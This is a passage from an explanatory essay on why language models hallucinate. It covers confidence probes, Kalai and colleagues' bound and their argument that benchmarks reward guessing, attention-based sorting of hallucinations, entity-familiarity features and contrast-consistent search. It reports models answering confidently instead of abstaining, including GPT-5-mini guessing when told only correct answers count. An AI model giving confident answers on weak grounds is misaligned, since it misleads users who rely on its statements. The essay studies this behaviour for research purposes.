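These findings are several years old and concern the probabilities behind the answers. More recent research has also examined what models state about their own knowledge, with much worse results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another case, the model said it did not know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the replies consistent in both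 cases. The examples suggest that an assistant's "I don't know" may be partly a habit that depends on the wording of the question, so its presence or absence does not reliably show what the model can recall.

### What models learn when they learn to predict their accuracy

If models register uncertainty, it matters what they register. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The researchers put each topic entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a model might train on other branches of medicine and then be tested on ophthalmology.

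Before training, the researchers asked each model how likely it was to be right. Its answers were almost unrelated to whether it was right, with an average correlation of 0.04 across models (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers then added small trainable components to each model and a linear probe on its final hidden state, and the average correlation on the test questions rose to 0.73. Because the first figure comes from verbal estimates and the second from a probe, training may account for only part of the improvement.

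Yax and colleagues wanted to know what the trained confidence was tracking, and compared it with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whether or not they are concentrated on the right option:

consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

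On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions about new topics, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many questions on which its accuracy was close to zero, because it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its accuracy often did.

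The same pattern appeared across datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence came closer to consistency as the questions differed more in meaning from the training questions. Consistency tracking also appeared early in training. It persisted when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared. The probe was therefore not just copying the model's output scores, from which anyone could compute consistency directly.

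This explains why a model can learn to report its confidence fairly well and still miss its most serious errors. When it spreads probability over several options, its answers are inconsistent, which warns that they may be wrong. When it has absorbed a false claim from its training text and gives nearly all the probability to one wrong option, its outputs look the same as when it is right. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the inside. A model can learn from its record, as an outside observer could, that it tends to fail at a certain kind of question, but this helps only on familiar topics.

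These results also count against a strong form of the view that models know the truth and say something else. Yax and colleagues trained the models directly to predict their own accuracy, so if a general sign of being wrong had been easy to find, the models should have learned to use it. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues' probes did little better than output probabilities when tested on unfamiliar kinds of question.

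However, confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy even on the new medical topics, and comparing two correlations cannot show that confidence held no information about accuracy beyond consistency. The models also made their predictions before answering, while the signal that Orgad and colleagues found was strongest at the answer. All ten models were small and answered without writing out their reasoning, so larger models that reason first may do better.

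### Why a model guesses in the first place

None of this explains why a model that registers uncertainty still answers. Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to both pretraining and post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers is a sign of uncertainty, but none of them expressed any doubt.

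An expanded version appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its central result concerns base models and holds even if the training text contains no errors:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, V is the set of valid texts, and |E| and |V| are the numbers of texts in them.
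- err is the probability that a text the model generates is in E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on a test that asks "Is it valid?" about each text. Half the test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked at random. The classifier is the model itself. It counts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
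- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the texts above this threshold, taken together, and their share of the training distribution.

Suppose a model must state one of 365 dates as the birthday of a person whose birthday was not in its training data. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, which is correct for the errors and wrong for the valid date. Valid texts make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365. If the model had learned the date and gave it a probability of 1, err_iiv would be zero and the bound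 would allow an error rate of zero.

The factor of 2 arises because an error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts. If texts below the threshold make up a large share of the training distribution, a calibrated model must generate such texts about as often. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, which is small, so the rest must be errors.

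A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and the bound allows for this through δ. If the training text always states the date, such a model gives all its probability to a reply that never appears in that text. Its δ is therefore 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions.

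Good calibration can lead to false statements. The uninformed model in the example is perfectly calibrated, since it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each date has that chance of being right. But to answer, it has to pick one date, and the reader sees that date without its probability.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound depends on how many facts are missing from the model's training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from that text. The researchers conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

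The exact theorem is slightly weaker. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20%, a hundred million examples and no miscalibration, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18%. With a million examples, it is only about 8%, because the correction for chance is larger.

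The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that an answer missing from the data cannot influence training. We can therefore treat each unseen birthday as if it were picked at random after training. No classifier fixed before the pick can separate that date from the others better than chance.

The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that questions come up as often as they did in training. It isn't useful for country capitals, which appear many times and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain some hallucinations, such as the invented references for which models are notorious. Authors and publishers repeat the titles of books and articles in many places, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way the model represents such facts may be the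 cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### When answering pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about unseen birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that developers care about discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit that could still be less than a flawed answer would earn. Under such grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday and so has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, whereas admitting ignorance would earn none.

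The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the expected score is 10p − 9.

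| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score when an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −8.97 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer under ordinary grading and abstain under this rule. To follow the rule, it needs a fairly accurate estimate of p, but it does not need to know the right answer. OpenAI notes that this can be easier for a weaker model, because a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate its confidence.

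### Evidence that models can abstain on the right questions

The grading method can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

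When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count and that it should make its best guess, it answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, only around 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. This is some of the clearest evidence for the guessing view. The model had a usable signal of which questions it was likely to get wrong, and whether it acted on that signal depended on the instructions, though more than half of the answers it gave without being told to guess were still wrong.

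In a similar test, Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) adjusted to penalties for errors, but far too little. When the penalty was one point, every model scored better if it had been told about it. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero even when told, so they would have done better to decline every question.

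The researchers made better use of the same signal with a simple check. They had each model answer twice, asked it whether the two answers agreed, and counted disagreement as an abstention. With no mention of a penalty, the check reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but its error rate, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 44% to 14%. Disagreement between two attempts was a good sign of error, and detecting it required no access to hidden states. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers that the model gave consistently, which Yax and colleagues also found hard to detect by training.

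Vempala, a co-author of this work, goes further in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and says that post-training destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The benchmark survey shows that the incentive exists, but it does not measure how much of any model's behaviour comes from it. Developers don't have to reward guessing in training just because public benchmarks do, and GPT-5-mini shows that they can release a model that often abstains. Whether answering confidently on weak grounds is dishonest is a separate question.

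### What the theory leaves open

Kalai and colleagues derive hallucination from a failure to tell valid statements from invalid ones, but their result does not settle whether models hold the truth internally. The classifier in their bound uses only the probabilities that the model gives to whole texts. If err_iiv, the classifier's error rate, is high, these probabilities separate true from false poorly. The model's hidden states may or may not separate them better, and the bound is the same in both cases.

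Two models could both spread their probability evenly over 365 dates, while only the first model's hidden states let a probe pick out the right date. Only the first would have hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, yet both would have the same err_iiv and hallucination rate. The bound therefore neither proves nor rules out extra information in hidden states.

The theorem about facts that appear once implies that some wrong answers cannot be cases of knowing the truth and saying something else. If a birthday follows no pattern and is absent from the training text, the model cannot encode it. At most, its hidden states could register that the name is unfamiliar. But a model may have stored a fact that it saw in training and failed to recall it, which is also one possible explanation for the invented references. The share of real hallucinations that falls into each group is an empirical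 question that the theory does not answer.

### How often current models guess

The most up-to-date comparison is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company Artificial Analysis revised it in October 2026. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either declined or did not get fully right. A model that never declines would have a rate close to 100%. The test also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

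Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Leading models thus differ widely in how often they answer when they could abstain, and the most accurate model did not have the lowest hallucination rate.

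A year earlier, guessing was more common among the leading models. Artificial Analysis (2025) found when it launched the test in November 2025 that leading models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report from early 2026, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, which implies that it gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and abstained on the rest. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, but this probably had little effect on hallucination rates, because models rarely missed those questions. Google's models, at least, have moved from nearly always guessing to usually abstaining.

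A model can reach a low rate by declining almost every question, so a low rate alone does not show that the model can tell what it knows. The lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list in September 2026 was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more informative because the model kept its errors low while answering most of the questions correctly.

Progress in getting models to abstain has not been uniform. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers, so it would rank higher on accuracy alone, but it also gives more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

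## The view that probes detect recall and familiarity, not truth

A model that answers a question correctly has usually recalled a fact from its training, while one that answers wrongly often had little to recall. A probe that detected recall rather than truth would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. It would fail when the model recalls something strongly linked to the subject that is not the answer.

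Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect recall and familiarity rather than truth. They build on earlier research into how models recall facts.

### How a model recalls a fact

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Cheang and colleagues describe three steps that lead to "Honolulu":

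- In the early layers, the hidden state at the end of Obama's name gathers information about him. Researchers call this enriching the subject.
- In the middle layers, attention passes some of this information on to the last word of the prompt, where the model is about to write the next one.
- In the upper layers, the model reads out the detail that the sentence asks for, and "Honolulu" becomes the most probable word.

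This account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, replacing the subject's enriched hidden states with those from earlier layers made attention extract the right detail up to 50% less often. When attention did put the right detail at the top of its output, that detail ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state. The hidden state for a name thus seems to hold traces of many facts, from which the model has to select one.

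Training text often mentions Obama together with Chicago, where he lived and worked, so models also link his name strongly to that city. A model that writes that he was born in Chicago may have gone through the same three steps but selected the wrong city. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. Their example of a correct completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong, because he taught there and studied elsewhere.

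An unassociated hallucination involves no such link between the subject and the answer. If a model has no information about a woman called Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, her name has little influence on the answer, which comes mainly from Portland being a plausible word after "was born in the city of".

### Sorting errors by how the model produced them

Cheang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by testing LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The birthplace examples above are illustrations and don't come from this set. LLaMA answered 3,506 correctly and 8,787 wrongly.

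The researchers then blocked attention from the subject's name, so that the words after it could no longer receive information about the person. If this changes the model's output probabilities a great deal, the model was relying on the subject. They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the output probabilities before and after the blocking. KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over all possible next tokens, weighted by P. The divergence is 0 if the blocking changes nothing. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no overlap. If all other words are treated as a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.40 when blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%, and about 0.0004 when it lowers the probability of "Portland" from 5% to 4%.

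Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors for LLaMA.

The threshold is quite demanding. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so an error can rely on the subject as much as those answers do and still count as unassociated. The method may also count some errors as associated when the model has only guessed. Many people share a surname with their father, and a model that guesses a father's name by repeating the surname relies heavily on the subject without recalling anything about the person. Cheang and colleagues left out relations such as citizenship, which a model could guess from surface patterns, but surnames allow a similar guess.

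### What detectors and refusal training could separate

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that associated errors depend on attention to the subject by definition, because they used the blocking experiment to sort the errors. They therefore looked for other similarities between associated errors and correct answers. When they corrupted the hidden states at the subject or at the last word of the prompt, the output changed in much the same way for both, and much less for unassociated errors.

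They also compared the hidden states at the last word across different questions. By layer 25 of LLaMA's 32, the average cosine similarity was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. When the model has little information about a person, its hidden state probably reflects mostly the wording the questions share.

The researchers then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The table shows the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers.

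| What the detector uses | LLaMA: associated | LLaMA: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

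Every method detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. With a cut-off of 0.5, the best LLaMA detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed also worked better for unassociated errors (AUROC 0.84) than for associated ones (0.62). The models that Yax and colleagues trained also performed poorly on consistent errors.

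The last row of the table is perhaps the strongest evidence against the idea that probes detect truth. A count of page views, which uses no information from the model, detected LLaMA's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87. The best probe reached 0.93, so much of its success could have come from detecting how well known the person was.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach LLaMA to decline questions. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing the wrong answers with refusals, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind, 28% of the questions on which it had made associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training taught it to refuse questions about unfamiliar people, but it showed no sign of being able to tell associated errors from correct answers.

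After being trained to refuse associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new ones. If the hidden states had clearly encoded falsehood, a thousand examples might have been enough for the model to learn to use that information. But the training made only a single pass over the data, so longer training might have worked better.

### Information about the question

Probes may partly detect how hard a question is for any model, as Ashuach and colleagues' results suggested. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict LLaMA-3-8B's errors with a separate language model of 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. This model saw only the questions, not LLaMA's hidden states. A classifier trained on its output still predicted LLaMA's errors with an AUROC between 0.67 and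 0.83 on six sets of questions. Even the type of question helps predict errors, since a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by chance than an open one.

On the set with the highest score, a probe on LLaMA's hidden states reached 0.89, only 0.06 more than the small model. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different topics, the scores fell to 0.58 for the small model and 0.70 for the probe, and the gap between them doubled to about 0.13. LLaMA's hidden states therefore held information about its own errors that the questions alone did not provide, but less than the original score of 0.89 suggested.

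Familiarity also seems to affect how models represent statements researchers give them to judge. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that true and false statements became harder to separate as their wording departed from typical training text. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgements of true statements were generally less stable when the researchers treated invented claims as true than when they treated well-known fiction as true.

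*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier researchers found in hidden states as agreement with the majority of examples in the training data. By that description, a widespread misconception would count as true. The paper also reports that models can develop a more abstract truth dimension that does not depend on vocabulary, though this emerges more slowly in training.

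### How much of the signal is left

The gap between the AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.93 in Cheang and colleagues' results is partly a product of how they sorted the errors. Their sorting put the errors with the strongest reliance on the subject into one group. Hidden states reflect how strongly a model relies on the subject, so these errors were bound to be harder to tell from correct answers than the rest. The probe's performance on errors that do not show weak reliance is more informative. For LLaMA, its AUROC on them was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so some signal remained.

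That remaining signal may not be truth either. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors to have a higher divergence than the average correct answer, so a probe could score somewhat above chance by detecting unusually strong reliance on the subject. But the detector that used attention to the subject reached only 0.58, which suggests that this effect is not large.

Associated errors were also a minority, at about 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. They were more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia page views:

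| LLaMA's answers | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least-viewed people and 29% for the most-viewed. The overall figure of 16% may understate how often users meet associated errors, because people probably ask chatbots about well-known subjects more often than such subjects appear in a random sample from a database. Larger models also know more subjects well, which might raise the share further, but Cheang and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

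By a rough calculation, a single detector that matched LLaMA's best score on each kind of error would have an AUROC of about 0.89 over all errors, or about 0.86 with the mix of errors found among the most-viewed people. A real detector would do worse, because adding associated errors to the training data lowered performance on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8, though that is still far above chance. Cheang and colleagues' results show limits on what the internal signal can detect and give good reason to doubt that it represents truth, but the signal is still useful for catching many errors.

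Their probes also appear to have read the hidden states before the model wrote its answer, either at the subject or at the end of the prompt. A probe cannot check an answer that has not been written yet. Orgad and colleagues' probe, which read the hidden states at the answer, was right in about half of the cases where the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Many of those repeated answers were probably associated errors, since associated errors tend to be consistent, and a probe that detected only recall should have favoured them. This is some evidence that hidden states at the answer hold information that those at the end of the prompt do not.

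### How models recognise familiar names

If familiarity explains much of the signal, models should have some internal representation of whether they know a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of directions chosen from many thousands:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

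Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and each a measures how strongly its direction is present. For any given hidden state, most a values are zero. Researchers call these directions features, and a feature is active if its a is above zero.

Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two details about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They searched for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other for all four types of subject. One such feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented song.

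The researchers tested whether the models used these features by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown subjects while steering its hidden states. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question. Adding the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented details about Wilson Brown where it would otherwise have declined. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, the model declined much less often. Adding the unknown-entity feature also made the model decline a question about a famous player.

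The autoencoder had learned these features from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have used an existing signal of familiarity.

The features also affected the second step of recall, in which attention components fetch details about a subject. These components normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. A model's recognition of a name may therefore influence both whether it answers and how much its answer draws on the name. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that the model relies less on the subject when it makes an unassociated error.

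These interventions were strong, adding vectors about twice as long as the hidden states. Their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions show that the features can control refusals, but reveal little about how much a feature contributes at its ordinary strength.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the same company. They used circuit tracing, which approximates part of the model with 30 million features and maps how these features strengthen or weaken one another.

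When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, led to this reply. For Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes led to uncertain replies such as "Underspecified". One result did not fit the account, because activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. A comparable change had worked in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment.

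Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, because they had to make large changes to get interesting effects. They also report that circuit tracing gives them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The mechanism may explain how some errors arise. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. Several features for known people and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

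In the Karpathy case, recognising the name had apparently switched off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. Once the model had started to answer, Karpathy's link to deep learning made a famous paper on that subject a plausible choice. This looks like an associated hallucination, although Lindsey and colleagues did not run the attention test that would classify it. The explanation does not require the model to represent the answer as false. If this explanation is right, such errors are not cases of knowing the truth and saying something else.

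Ferrando and colleagues also found a relevant signal other than recognition. They searched a 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma for features that differed between right and wrong answers, using only questions that the model had answered. One feature, read just before the answer began, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active in passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature seems to represent that something is unknown, so it fits better with the view that models register uncertainty and guess than with the view that they know the right answer.

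### Two sources of the signal

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* examines what probes can detect once an answer exists. The researchers tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They trained linear probes on hidden states in the answer to predict whether the answer was wrong, then investigated where the probes' information came from.

Suppose a model answers "Columbia" when asked for the capital of South Carolina. The researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". If this changed the probe's classification of the answer, they called the case question-anchored, because the signal depended on information from the question. If the classification stayed the same, they called it answer-anchored. Blocking random words in the question had much less effect.

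Two other experiments tested the distinction. The first took correct answers and replaced the subject of the question with a subject from another question, which would normally make the answer wrong. The probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases. The second removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

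Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects, so the researchers link the source of the signal to what the model knows. But the method could produce part of this pattern. If blocking the question generally pushes the probe towards the output "wrong", its output will change mostly for answers it had classified as correct. If the probe is at all accurate, those answers will be correct more often than the rest, whatever the source of the signal.

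Probes that use the distinction perform somewhat better, which suggests that it is more than an artefact. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a single probe had an AUROC of 0.78. Training a separate probe for each kind of case, and weighting the two by how likely the case was to be of each kind, raised this to 0.81. Weighting them at random lowered it to 0.69.

An answer-anchored signal is probably further from a check of truth, even though it may sound like a direct check of what the model has written. "Columbia" is neither true nor false without a question, so a signal that stays the same when the question is removed cannot depend on whether a one-word answer fits the question. It might instead reflect visible features of the answer, such as its length, which Villuri and colleagues found predict correctness well.

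Longer answers are a partial exception. An answer such as "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina" contains a complete claim, which the model could in principle check without the question. However, answer-anchored cases were most common for obscure subjects, where the model probably has little stored knowledge to check the claim against.

The question-anchored signal is a better candidate because it depends on the relation between question and answer. When the researchers replaced South Carolina with another subject, "Columbia" usually became wrong and the probe's output often changed, as it should if the probe detects truth. But a probe that detects only the strength of an association would behave the same way, since a subject from a random question is unlikely to have a strong link to Columbia.

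To tell whether a probe detects truth or association, researchers would have to make an answer false while keeping the association strong. For example, they could use "Chicago" as the answer both to where Obama taught, which is true, and to where he was born, which is false. A probe that detects truth should score the two answers differently, while one that detects association should score them nearly the same.

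## Whether contrast-consistent search finds what a model takes to be true

The probes described so far learned from answers that researchers had labelled true or false. Such a probe may learn the labellers' mistakes, and nobody can train one on questions whose answers are unknown. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns and colleagues expected a model's representation of truth to obey this rule, and few other features to do so.

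### How the method works

CCS starts from yes-no questions. Researchers attach both answers to each question, which gives a contrast pair:

- x+: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x−: "Are cats mammals? No"

They run the model on both texts and record the hidden state at the last token. The two hidden states differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the words, they subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. If about half of each group is true, this should preserve the difference between true and false texts.

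They then fit a linear probe, p = sigmoid(w·h + b), to the adjusted hidden states. Training adjusts w and b to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The right-hand term measures confidence and is zero when either probability is zero.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
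|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could score perfectly on the consistency term alone by always giving 0.5, and on the confidence term alone by always giving 0.

To answer a question, the researchers average p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which both estimate the probability of "yes". If p(x+) is 0.9 and p(x−) is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

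The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that gives high values to false statements can also have a low loss. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations on the test set and reported the better one, so their accuracy figures cannot fall below 50%. They also described a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and". Such a statement is true only if both its parts are, so false ones should be more common. Bashkansky (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this idea to make the method fully unsupervised.

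### What it achieved

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, identifying the topic of a text, choosing the more plausible ending to a story and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with querying the model, after shifting the cut-off so that the model gave each answer half the time. They used a probe trained with labels as an upper bound.

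| Model | Query | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| **Average** | **67.2%** | **71.2%** | **83.7%** |

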